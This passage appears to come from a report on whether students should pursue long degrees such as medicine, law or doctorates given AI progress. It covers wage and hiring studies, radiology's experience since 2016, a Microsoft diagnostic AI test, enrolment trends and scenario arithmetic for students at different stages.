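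How much a benefit must be worth each year depends heavily on whether it survives AI. With a premium of 2W that disappears in 2042, the student falls 1.76W short. A benefit that lasts from 2037 until 2070, such as knowledge the student could enjoy for its own sake, makes up this shortfall if it is worth 0.11W a year to the student, or about $10,000 at a wage of $90,000. If the benefit comes from practising medicine and ends with the job in 2042, it has to be worth 0.51W a year, or about $46,000.

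Some doctors, but not all, would probably value their work that much. In repeated anonymous polls by the White Coat Investor, about 35% of doctors said they would stop work at once if they received $10 million, 55% would work less, and 10% would carry on as before. The polls are informal, the respondents follow a website about money, and some may already be close to retirement. Still, the results suggest that most doctors value some of their work for reasons other than pay, and few value all of it that way.

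### Schools that teach what AI is about to cheapen

A student who calculates the premium from today's salaries may be relying on figures that will no longer apply in 2037. Schools can make the same mistake when they decide what to teach. Peterson models a planner who divides students' time between two skills, A (such as routine programming) and B (such as negotiation or critical thinking). AI makes A easier to teach, but it also lowers what employers pay for A by doing the same work cheaply.

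Peterson's naive planner chooses t_A, the time spent on skill A, to maximise:

p_A · f_A(t_A, K) + p_B · f_B(T − t_A, K)

K is the amount of AI in the economy, T is the total study time, and the two functions f give the skill that students gain. The prices p_A and p_B are the wages for each skill at some earlier level of AI, and the planner never updates them. An informed planner solves the same problem with the wages that will apply at the actual K.

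At the earlier level of AI, both planners make the same choice. As K rises, the naive planner sees that students learn A faster and gives it more time, still valuing it at the old wage, while the informed planner sees that A's wage is falling and gives it less time. Peterson defines the mismatch as the gap between their choices as a share of total study time, and proves that it keeps growing as K rises.

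Suppose, for example, that skill grows with the square root of study time and that both planners at first divide the time equally between two skills. AI then makes teaching skill A 20% more effective and halves the wage that A earns. The naive planner raises A's share to 59%, while the informed planner cuts it to 26%, so students who follow the naive plan spend about a third of their time on the wrong skill. If both effects were half as large, the shares would be 55% and 40%, and about 14% of study time would go to the wrong skill.

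The proof depends on AI lowering A's wage enough to outweigh the improvement in teaching. It also matters whether the skills AI helps to teach are the same ones it can replace at work. Peterson asked 20 educators how much AI would help to teach various skills, and compared their answers with a ranking, made with language models, of how easily AI could replace each skill. Across 90 skills, the two were moderately related, with a rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. Skills that scored high on both tended to be procedural, with answers that can be checked. Peterson treats the result as suggestive because the sample was small and the ranking reflects expectations about AI rather than its observed effects on jobs.

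A slowdown makes the mismatch grow more slowly but doesn't reverse it. In the model, the mismatch depends on how much AI the economy uses (K), so it would keep growing after capability plateaued if employers continued to adopt AI. If K stopped rising, the mismatch would stay where it was, because the naive planner never looks at new wages. Real schools eventually notice when graduates struggle to find work, so a slowdown would help them more than it helps the planner, since their information would go out of date more slowly and they would have time to change the curriculum. A student on a ten-year path would gain less, because they would have chosen a specialty long before the curriculum changed.

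Peterson also considers a skill for which pay doesn't rise steadily with ability. People with basic knowledge of programming can use and check AI's work, and experts can design systems that AI can't, but those in between compete with AI directly. An informed planner would aim for the basic level or for expertise, while the naive planner might train a whole class to the level in between. This makes leaving a long course early riskier than the option-value calculation suggests, because a student who leaves halfway may have paid for skills whose market value AI has lowered.

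Further progress could also change which of the two good choices is better. If AI began to lower experts' pay, the informed planner might switch abruptly from expertise to basic knowledge. A slowdown could postpone that switch, keeping a long specialisation worthwhile for longer. But if AI was going to raise experts' pay by making them more productive, a slowdown would postpone that rise too.

Peterson suggests that governments and industry groups publish forecasts of what different skills will earn, with several scenarios and their uncertainties instead of a single figure. For someone entering medical school in 2027, these forecasts would have to start with earnings ten years ahead.

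## Studies of pay, hiring and the use of AI at work

By late 2026 economists had more than three years of data on pay and hiring since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, though nobody could yet observe what a specialist would earn in 2037. In the occupations most exposed to AI, a year of schooling had lost a little of its value, and young people were finding it harder to get a first job. Experienced workers had seen no comparable fall in employment. Radiologists, whose jobs a leading AI researcher had expected to vanish by 2021, were in short supply.

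### The value of a year of schooling

In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero distinguish codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, from the knowledge that comes only with practice. A surgeon learns by operating, for instance, when the tension in a tissue is wrong. Schools mostly supply codified knowledge, and so does generative AI. In the economists' model the two sources simply add up:

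Z = E + M

E is the codified knowledge that a worker brings from school, M is the codified knowledge that AI supplies, and Z is the total available for the job. The percentage by which another year of school raises pay is then:

r = λ · θ · h, where h = E / Z

Here λ is the percentage that a year of school adds to a worker's codified knowledge, θ is the share of the job's value that comes from codified knowledge, whether the worker's or AI's, and h is the worker's share of that knowledge. If the worker supplies nine units and AI one, h is 90%. If AI's contribution then doubles, h falls to 82%, and the return to a year of school falls from 7.5% to about 6.8% even if θ stays the same. The worker knows as much as before and may earn more, but has a smaller percentage lead in pay over a colleague with less schooling.

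The prediction about experience also assumes that codified and practical knowledge are complements, so that more of one makes the other more useful. If so, practice becomes more valuable when codified knowledge is easy to get, especially early in a career, when people learn fastest from practice. Later on, part of a worker's experience is in routines for older tools, which lose value when the tools change.

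The economists tested this on 655,919 observations from an American government survey of pay, covering January 2018 to June 2026. They used an index, built before ChatGPT, that ranks occupations by how much the abilities they require overlap with what AI can do. The top quarter includes software developers, financial managers and lawyers, and the bottom quarter includes truck drivers, construction labourers and waiters. They measured how the returns to schooling and experience changed in the top quarter after November 2022, then subtracted the change in the bottom quarter to remove anything that affected both groups equally. The results are in log points, which at this size are almost the same as percentage points.

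| One more year of | Change in what it adds to pay, exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| Schooling | −0.55, from 7.5 |
| Experience, for someone with 3 years | +0.26 |
| Experience, for someone with 15 years | No clear change |
| Experience, for someone with 25 years | −0.12 |

Before ChatGPT, workers in these occupations with four extra years of schooling earned about 35% more. At the new return, they earn about 32% more. AI had therefore removed about a fourteenth of the return to schooling, far less than the "most of the premium" that defines an erosion date. The fall was no larger in later years than in the first, although AI improved enormously in between, so a student can't project it forward as a trend.

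The schooling result held up in most of the economists' checks. They found no similar break at the start of the pandemic, and leaving out computer occupations changed the estimate only to −0.49. The result is more sensitive to how high earners' pay is handled. The survey does not disclose exact pay above a cap, which was about $150,000 a year until 2023, when the Census Bureau changed the figure it records for people above it. The estimate is −0.53 with one consistent cap, but only −0.09 with the recorded figures unadjusted. A working paper by the economist Absawy, based on the same survey, reports a rising education premium, and different handling of top pay may partly explain this. Most specialist physicians earn more than the cap, so the survey is least informative about the people with the longest education.

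The gain for early experience is less certain. It became much weaker when the economists used a different index of exposure to AI. It could also come from a change in who gets hired. If firms hire fewer beginners and choose only the most able, the average pay of those beginners rises even if experience has become no more valuable.

### Substitutes and complements

Whether AI raises or lowers the reward for study also depends on the tasks it leaves to people. In *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, Chen and Meng (2026) model a worker's output on a task as the worker's own contribution plus a fixed amount from AI. If an expert produces ten units and a novice five, and AI adds five to each, the expert goes from producing twice as much as the novice to one and a half times as much. They cite a study of customer support in which AI raised the share of problems that novices solved by 35% but barely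 helped the best performers.

Pay depends on the price of each task as well. In the model, a task's price relative to others is proportional to:

y^(−1/σ)

Here y is the amount of the task that the economy produces, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Tasks are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Suppose AI doubles the number of medical scans that hospitals can have read, while the number of patient consultations stays the same. If σ is 2, the relative price of a reading falls by 29% and spending on readings rises by 41% relative to spending on consultations, so money moves towards the work that AI does. If σ is 0.5, the relative price falls by 75% and relative spending on readings halves. Patients need more consultations than doctors can offer, so money moves towards the doctors.

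Chen and Meng conclude that the return to education falls when tasks are substitutes and rises when they are complements. One step of their argument is wrong as written. They say the price of the AI-assisted task rises when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, but under their formula a task gets cheaper as it becomes more abundant, whatever the value of σ. When tasks are complements, the gain goes to people whose education prepared them for the other tasks. Education could therefore lose value in programming and gain it in nursing or management.

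Nobody has a reliable value for σ. Chen and Meng explain that it can't be estimated from pay data for whole occupations, because every occupation mixes tasks that AI affects differently. They also predict that employers will rely more on credentials once AI makes everyone's work look alike, which would support the value of a degree even as knowledge became cheaper, though they note that this prediction is untested.

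### Fewer first jobs

AI seems to have affected hiring more than pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP. The August 2026 version follows a fixed set of firms up to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It divides occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could speed up.

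From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed group was therefore 19% smaller than it would have been if it had kept pace (89% of its starting size instead of 110%). In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Firms hired fewer young people than before but did not dismiss more of them.

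Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use Anthropic's model Claude for tasks in each occupation. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over to the model, but not in those where users mostly worked through tasks with it. In the second group, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. Base pay hardly changed in either group, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

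Other data also show declines among young workers. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses American administrative records that cover nearly all employers, rather than one payroll company's clients. It reports that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed fifth of industry and state combinations, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports a decline in Sweden that is clearest among software developers and customer service staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites Danish and American studies that found no effect on overall employment. Employment can fall among young workers without a visible effect on the total, since workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

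### How much of the decline is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and some of those differences mattered before ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes this objection. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, but the other 17 came after November 2022 and are harder to explain as a return to normal.

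Interest rates are another possible cause, because they began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* argues that blaming AI is a mistake. But construction and other occupations that high rates hurt most tend to have little exposure to AI, and controlling for interest rates barely changed the ADP estimate. Tucker found that rate changes might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment, but not the sudden drop in hiring.

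The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) emphasises an economy-wide hiring slump, which hurts people who don't yet have a job more than those who do. A general slump can't easily explain why young people fared worse mainly in occupations where users hand work to AI, though it may have made the overall problem worse.

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least AI-exposed fifths halved, from 18 to 9 points. In a second sample, it fell to 6 points and was no longer statistically significant. The smaller figure is closer to the truth if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, but if AI replaces what colleges teach, the comparison removes part of the effect being measured.

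The size of the gap also depends on the data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP records but 2 in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services. They disagreed most for education, health and public administration, where the survey showed young people's employment growing faster in the exposed occupations. A change in the survey's population weights may account for some of that. Even so, there is little sign that AI had reduced the number of young people working in health care.

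AI probably caused part of the decline in entry-level hiring, but the full 19% can't be attributed to it. Whatever the cause, a poor job market for new graduates lowers the wage that a medical student gives up while studying.

### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised medical schools and hospitals to stop training radiologists. He expected computers to replace them within five years, according to Assodigitale's *L’IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026), an Italian report. The forecast seemed reasonable at the time because hospitals already stored most scans digitally, which gave developers plenty of examples, and neural networks were best at finding patterns in images.

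AI entered radiology faster than any other medical specialty. Eadicicco (2026), in *This job has become the ultimate case study*, reports that 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices approved by American regulators were for radiology. The software puts urgent scans first in the queue, sharpens images and helps summarise reports. Doctors still make the diagnoses, examine patients and write most of the reports.

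Demand for radiologists still grew. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts their average salary in 2025 at $571,000, about twice the older average for all American physicians. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

Someone who ignored Hinton and started medical school in 2016 would have finished a ten-year course in 2026. The formula for the value of a long education implies that a radiologist on the average salary who could otherwise have earned $90,000 recovers ten years of lost wages in a little over two years of practice. New radiologists presumably earn less than the average, so they may need somewhat longer. A pay premium that large can make up for the lost wages even if it doesn't last long.

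Hinton has since said that the forecast was only about reading images, according to Al Bayan's *توقّعوا نهايتهم فارتفعت رواتبهم..مهنة تهزم نبوءات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic account of the Fortune article by Quiroz-Gutierrez. Machines had not replaced people even at that task by 2026, but the devices in hospitals were mostly narrow tools, each built for a particular job such as measuring a tumour. They are a poor guide to the effect of AI that can investigate a whole case. An economist in the same Fortune article thought most jobs were reasonably safe only as long as AI did not leap towards general intelligence.

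### Microsoft's diagnostic test

Microsoft published a test of such a system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* in October 2026 and announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The system has AI play a panel of clinical experts (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, 2026). Starting from a short description of a patient, the simulated experts propose diagnoses, ask questions, argue over which tests are worth ordering, and revise their view as results come in. Generalist physicians worked through cases in the same way and could consult reference works.

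| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 more typical emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

*Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that the AI's estimated testing costs were also lower, at between a third and a half of the physicians'.

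The results of such comparisons depend heavily on the test conditions. In an earlier version of the test from 2025, Microsoft did not let the physicians use textbooks or search engines, and they solved 19.9% of the journal cases, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Even in the 2026 version, the physicians were generalists working on cases that a journal had published because they were hard. In a hospital, a generalist would send many of those patients to a specialist. The emergency cases are the fairer comparison, and the AI still led by 33 points on those.

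Those cases did not represent emergency patients as a whole, however. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that Microsoft used records with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, which excluded patients who went home without a clear answer. Clinicians also reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the official diagnosis in 13.

All the questioning took place in writing. A second AI answered from the patient's file and could make up a plausible answer if the file had none. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves and sometimes mention the important symptom last. The test also didn't require examining a patient or noticing that someone looked ill. It stopped at the diagnosis, so it can't show whether patients would have received better treatment or lived longer. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the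 system directly and researchers will compare its assessments with those of independent physicians.

On written cases in 2026, an AI working alone did better than generalist doctors working without it at differential diagnosis, the work of deciding between possible diseases. The results still count against the assumption that AI mainly amplifies an experienced doctor's judgement in this task, which Chen and Meng give as an example of that effect.

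### Between a test score and a lost job

A hospital can't dismiss its doctors because of such a score, since licensing laws restrict who may diagnose and treat patients. If a licensed physician has to check and sign every report, the software can shorten the work but can't take over the job. A hospital that let software report alone would also need a manufacturer or an insurer to accept the risk of paying for its mistakes, and either would probably want evidence from real patients first.

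Demand can grow along with productivity. Al Bayan notes that AI made scans faster and cheaper, and doctors ordered many more of them. If AI allows each radiologist to handle 30% more scans while the number of scans rises by 40%, hospitals need about 8% more radiologists. But rising demand protects jobs only up to a point. If AI let each radiologist handle ten times as many scans, the number of scans would also have to rise tenfold to keep every radiologist employed.

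Much of the work is also physical. Interventional radiologists guide instruments through the body, and technicians position patients and operate the scanners. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) describes a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, and software that reads images instantly does not shorten a patient's wait for the scan.

A doctor who is less accurate than AI may still be worth keeping alongside it. Assodigitale gives an example from Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University, in which AI finds 95% of the nodules on lung scans and radiologists find 90%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would miss only 0.5%, a tenth of what the AI misses alone. In practice some nodules are hard for both to find, so the benefit would be smaller. It would also shrink as AI improved. If AI found 99.9% of nodules, a radiologist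 could add at most one nodule in a thousand, and a hospital might stop paying for the second reading.

The second reading is useful only if the doctor can recognise the machine's mistakes. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice an error. Residents therefore have to learn to read scans that AI could read for them. This is a reason to keep the long education, though somebody has to pay for practice that produces little extra output.

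Organisations also need time to change how they work. René Vidal, a professor of engineering and radiology quoted by Eadicicco, estimates that an AI tool may need around eight years to get through development, clinical testing and regulatory approval. Hospitals then have to buy it, connect it to their records and teach people to use it. Other products may move faster. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, expects major deployments of MAI-DxO in 2027, two years after the first published test, though company leaders have usually missed the dates they predicted.

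### The job market during a plateau

Because of these delays, employers would keep adopting AI for years after it stopped improving. If progress stopped at the start of 2028 and a company then began building a diagnostic tool on the best model available, Vidal's estimate implies that the tool would reach hospitals in about 2036. That is a year before a medical student who starts in 2027 would qualify. Hospitals would keep receiving new products and adapting jobs to them throughout those eight years, even though the underlying AI was no longer improving.

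A plateau might even speed up adoption. A hospital would have less reason to delay a large purchase if it didn't expect a much better system to be on sale within a year, and regulators find it easier to test a product that doesn't keep changing.

Some effects appear quickly where no licence or approval is needed. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Larger employers have changed more gradually. In the ADP data, the shortfall in young people's jobs took more than three and a half years to reach 19%, and only four percentage points of it came after July 2025.

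Those firms hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, and a firm that cuts jobs this way shrinks only as fast as people leave. If a tenth of the staff left each year and the firm replaced nobody, its workforce would take about six and a half years to halve. So cuts that began just before a plateau could continue well into it.

For a student, the delay makes today's job market a poor guide to the effects of today's AI. If tools take eight years to reach hospitals, a radiologist's salary in 2026 reflects AI that companies began developing around 2018. A slowdown from 2028 to 2031 would affect hospital work between about 2036 and 2039, or between 2030 and 2033 if products arrive as quickly as Suleyman expects. With the eight-year delay, AI could change the profession rapidly throughout the student's time in medical school and most of residency, even though progress at the frontier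 had slowed years before.

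## What students are doing and what they are advised

The entry-level job market has weakened. Almost half of American college students say AI has made them think about changing majors, though far fewer have done so. Computer science enrollment is falling quickly, but applications to medical and law schools have risen.

### Worry and switching

Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports an October 2025 survey of 2,368 students on bachelor's degrees and 1,433 on associate degrees, which usually take two years. Among bachelor's students, 42% had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing subject because of AI, compared with 56% of associate students. Across both groups, 16% said they had already changed for that reason. The respondents came from an online panel that people choose to join, so they may not be typical. Students who switched for several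 reasons may also remember AI as the main one because it is in the news.

Students in vocational courses (71%) and technology (70%) were the most likely to have thought about switching majors, according to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026). The vocational figure is surprising because people often recommend the skilled trades as a refuge from AI. *A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors* (Shibu, 2026) reports that among students who did switch, 26% moved to the social sciences, 17% to business and 13% to technology. Many of these students may not have reduced their risk, since degrees in social science and business lead largely to office jobs, which AI can affect too.

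In autumn 2026, computer science enrolment fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges and by 10.4% at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Enrolment in health subjects grew by 6.2% at four-year colleges and 2.0% at graduate level. These figures do not show why students chose their subjects. They are also preliminary, covering 7.9 million enrolments at 46% of the institutions that report to the Clearinghouse, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026).

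US computer science programmes lost 18.4% of their undergraduates and 27.1% of their graduate students over two years, according to *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Rembert, 2026). AI probably explains part of the decline, because recent graduates were struggling to find programming jobs. But new foreign enrolment at American universities also fell by 17% in 2025, which probably reduced graduate computer science enrolment sharply. Some students may have switched to data science or data analytics. Nearly 80,000 were studying those subjects by autumn 2025, and the National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* describes rapid growth in both. Students were not abandoning technical subjects in general, since engineering enrolment also grew by more than 6% in 2026.

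### Demand for the long courses

For entry in 2025, 54,699 people applied to American MD-granting medical schools, 5.3% more than for 2024, and 23,440 started, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical school enrollment surpasses 100,000 in 2025*. Applications are the better guide to demand because schools limit the number of places. The AAMC reports that the number of first-time applicants rose by 8.4%. Most of these people applied in 2024, before AI's recent acceleration, so the figures don't measure how students reacted to it.

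The Law School Admission Council (LSAC, 2026) counted 26,740 law school applicants for 2027 entry by 10 November 2026, up 10.0% on a year earlier and 37.2% on two years earlier. Part of the rise could come from people applying earlier, since only 30% of the year before's eventual applicants had applied by the same point. Competition gives them a reason to apply early, as the share of applicants who won a place fell to 65% in 2025, the lowest since 2006 (AccessLex Institute, 2026).

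Kaplan, an education company, surveyed admissions officers for *Another Fierce Law School Admissions Cycle Looms Large* (2025), and 56% called the political climate the main factor or a major driver of the previous year's surge in law school applications. AI may even have added to the number of applicants, because a graduate who can't find a first job gives up less by staying in education. The rise in applications therefore doesn't show that future lawyers expect AI to slow down.

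Demand for doctorates is harder to judge, because universities have cut the number of places. In *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, Miller and Smith (2026) report that applications to 55 research universities for autumn 2026 rose by 3% among Americans and fell by 21% from abroad, while the universities admitted 15% fewer people. They blame uncertain federal research funding. They work for the universities' association, which lobbies for that funding, but cuts in grants explain why admissions fell while American applications rose, and fear of AI doesn't. In *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, Quinn (2026) reports from a government survey that the number of new full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health fell by 10% from 2024 to 2025, but this may also reflect fewer places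 rather than weaker demand.

More students are taking short courses. The number on certificate courses at community colleges rose by 28.3% between autumn 2021 and autumn 2025 (Fernando, 2026, *What Changing College Enrollment Trends Reveal About the Future of Work*). AI can't be the cause of all this growth, because certificates cover health and office work as well as trades, and the pandemic had brought community colleges to a low point in 2021.

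There is much less evidence that AI makes students leave or postpone their studies. Gallup (2026) names stress and cost as the reasons students consider leaving. New limits on federal loans may lead some people to defer law school, according to Hill (2026) in *LSAC president Sudha Setty reflects on dynamic landscape of law school admissions*.

### Medical students' choice of specialty

Medical students who stay can still choose a different specialty because of AI. In *Knowledge and Perceptions of AI Among Medical Students in Morocco*, a survey of about 576 students, 56% said they were not inclined to choose a specialty that AI heavily influences, and 63% expected radiology to be the most affected. But in *Experiences and Perceptions of Clinical and Graduate Medical Students Regarding AI*, a survey of 400 Syrian students and graduates, 11% said that AI had influenced their choice. The countries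 and questions differ, but the gap resembles the one between the share of American students who think about switching and the share who switch.

Many medical students seem to expect AI to affect their careers, though not necessarily for the worse. In mid-2025, 42.5% of the 1,342 French students in *Perceptions, Attitudes, and Use of AI by Medical Students* expected AI to affect their careers within five years. In *A Case-Based Framework for Teaching Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medical Education*, 66% of 101 American students about to start residency expected an effect on their careers, but only 15.9% were pessimistic about it.

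### Two futures for comparing advice

Advice about long degrees usually includes a forecast of AI progress, which may matter more than the advice itself. In one hypothetical future, AI keeps its recent pace and the extra pay of specialists and lawyers disappears at the start of 2035. In another, AI progresses at half that pace from 2028 through 2032, which delays the loss of that extra pay by two and a half years, to the middle of 2037. The medical students discussed below all follow a ten-year path.

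| Student in December 2026 | Qualifies | Years of extra pay, rapid progress | Years of extra pay, slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will enter medical school in 2027 | 2037 | 0 | 0 |
| Third-year medical student | 2034 | 0.5 | 3 |
| First-year resident | 2032 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Resident or fellow with 18 months left | 2028 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Will enter law school in 2027 | 2030 | 4.5 | 7 |

The 2035 date is an assumption, chosen because it falls at a time when a slowdown could matter to people already studying. Licensing and slow adoption could easily delay it.

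### Tarifi's warning

Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team, warned in August 2025 that medical and law degrees take so long, compared with the speed of AI, that students may be "throwing away" years of their lives. Fore (2026), in *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*, also reports his view that by the time a student finishes a doctorate in AI, the opportunity will be gone and even the application of AI to robots will be solved. A doctorate begun in 2025 would typically end around 2031, so he was forecasting extremely rapid progress.

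For someone about to enter medical school, a five-year slowdown changes whether the warning is right only if the date at the recent pace falls between 2035 and 2050. If the date is 2035, the warning is right even with the slowdown, which is too short to bring any extra pay. If the date is 2050, the warning is wrong even without a slowdown, because the student gets more than 12 years of a specialist's pay.

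Tarifi also treats law and medicine alike, although law school takes only three years. The prospective lawyer in the table gets some return in both scenarios, but whether it is enough to justify law school depends on tuition and on the job the student gives up.

His forecast for AI research looks more plausible than it did in 2025, given how much of that research AI now does at Anthropic. His alternative is less convincing. He suggests a niche such as AI for biology, or no degree at all, but an AI that could do AI research would probably be useful in biology too. He also advises young people to learn to connect deeply with others, which is worth doing whether or not his forecast is right but isn't a way to earn a living by itself.

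### Why a doctorate is different

A doctoral student is often more like a junior researcher than a pupil, especially after the first year or two of classes. Some career advisers therefore argue that whether to do a doctorate depends much more on how well a person suits a particular project and supervisor than on when AI will overtake human researchers. They also warn against planning around a forecaster's median date for that.

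Simple arithmetic shows when this argument works. Suppose human researchers stay useful for another 12 years and a doctorate takes six. If students produced no research during the degree, it would have to double their annual output afterward for their total to match what they would have produced by going straight into a research job. A slowdown that kept human researchers useful for another two and a half years would lower the requirement to 1.7 times. If students are half as productive as employed researchers during the degree, the requirement is 1.5 times without the slowdown and 1.35 times with it. That difference is small enough that the quality of supervision could easily matter more than the slowdown.

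The argument for a doctorate fails if progress is very fast. If human researchers stay useful for only seven years, the doctorate has to make a person four times as productive in the one year that remains. Students who expect shorter timelines should therefore require a better personal fit before starting. In AI, companies have far more compute than universities, which is another reason to try for a research job first.

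Some careers, such as being a professor, more or less require a doctorate, so students who leave early have to pursue a different career rather than start the same one six years sooner. This is true whether or not AI progress slows, but so is the risk of losing funding during the doctorate. Miller and Smith describe students who had to abandon their original projects after agencies cancelled grants, and some lost more than a year.

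### Declining residency

Near the end of his studies at Harvard Medical School, Aditya Jain chose to found a company. His essay for Op-Med describes an AI platform that interviewed a patient, proposed diagnoses and drafted the notes, leaving a physician to read and approve its recommendation. He expects physicians to remain, but thinks their work may shrink to customer service with legal liability.

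Jain's most specific evidence is a radiology test on which qualified radiologists score 83% and residents 45%. Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 30%, and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% by January 2026. Jain calls that a gain of 27 points in a year, but the difference is 21. At 21 points a year, AI would match qualified radiologists in mid-2027. At half that rate, it would match them in early 2029, still before Jain would have finished residency in 2030. A slowdown therefore wouldn't restore residents' lead on this test. But a test score doesn't determine what hospitals will pay for, and radiologists' pay has so far risen despite similar forecasts.

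He also thinks residents spend most of their 80-hour weeks providing service and get too little of the focused practice and feedback that build skill. If so, hospitals should change residency whether or not AI progress slows. But residents also need practice on ordinary cases to catch a machine's mistakes, as Wu argues about radiology.

Founding a company is also a bet on timing. Jain believes that the next few years will decide how medicine uses AI. A slowdown would leave more time for a founder who finished residency first, while very rapid progress might let competitors copy a young company's product cheaply. He advises other students to do residency if they find meaning in seeing patients. This advice is sounder than his forecast because those students get some of that meaning during the training itself, whatever happens to specialists' pay.

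### Starting, halfway and nearly finished

On the table's dates, a resident with 18 months left should finish on financial grounds, whether AI progress stays rapid or slows. So should most first-year residents. If residents earn half of what they could earn elsewhere, a first-year resident gives up a little under three years of outside wages by finishing. If the extra pay afterward is twice the outside wage, that resident gains five years of outside wages under rapid progress and ten after a slowdown.

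A slowdown matters most to the third-year medical student. Finishing costs this student about four and a half years of the wages they could earn elsewhere. It returns the equivalent of one year of those wages under rapid progress, or six after a slowdown. Tuition and the long wait for the money would use up roughly all of the gain after a slowdown, so the student would come close to breaking even instead of taking a clear loss. The end of medical school, before applying to residency, is a natural time to reconsider, and the evidence about AI's pace will be better by then.

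Someone who hasn't started medical training loses little by choosing a different path. For that person, a medical career makes financial sense only if AI doesn't remove the extra pay until well after 2035. A moderate slowdown from 2028 isn't enough on its own to justify the career.

### Choices that keep their value

Students in paid training lose less if AI arrives early, and still get a qualification if it arrives late. Some South Korean universities run semiconductor programmes with companies that offer jobs on graduation. Among top science pupils who used one admissions firm's website, 16.3% applied to such programmes for 2027 entry, up from 7.3%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Fewer top-ranked students go all-in on medical schools*. The firm attributed part of the shift to fewer medical places on the usual admission route. Of these pupils, 87.5% still applied to medicine.

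A guaranteed job ties the student to one industry, however. Chip makers would do well if AI kept advancing rapidly, but they might stop hiring if investors caused a slowdown by cutting spending on data centres. In health care, an apprenticeship or a job with tuition support would be less exposed to that risk. In return, the student usually accepts low pay at first, takes a slower course or promises to stay with the employer.

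Early exits from a long education are useful if each stage is enough to qualify the student for a job. A student could qualify as a nurse with a two-year associate degree in 2029, then earn a bachelor's degree while working. Much of nursing is physical, which should help protect the job if AI progresses rapidly, and a slowdown would leave time to study further. The drawback is greatest if progress is slow and the student still wants to be a physician. Nursing courses don't cover all the science that medical schools require, and training as a nurse first could delay a specialist's career by several years.

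Transferable credit makes such a route cheaper only if the next college accepts it towards the intended degree. A student who enrols without first getting that college's agreement risks paying for the same course twice. Doctoral programmes often let students leave with a master's degree, and some students leave for better offers. Fore describes a computer science student at the University of Chicago who dropped out for a salary in the high six figures at ByteDance. Offers like that depend on demand for AI skills, so a student can't count on getting one after a slowdown.

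Borrowing less also helps whether or not AI progress slows, because graduates still owe the debt if the extra pay from a degree disappears. But a cheaper college may have a weaker reputation, and working during a course leaves less time to study. A prospective medical or law student who can't get a cheaper place may have to delay entry to save money, and if AI progress slows, each year of delay loses them a year of a professional's pay.
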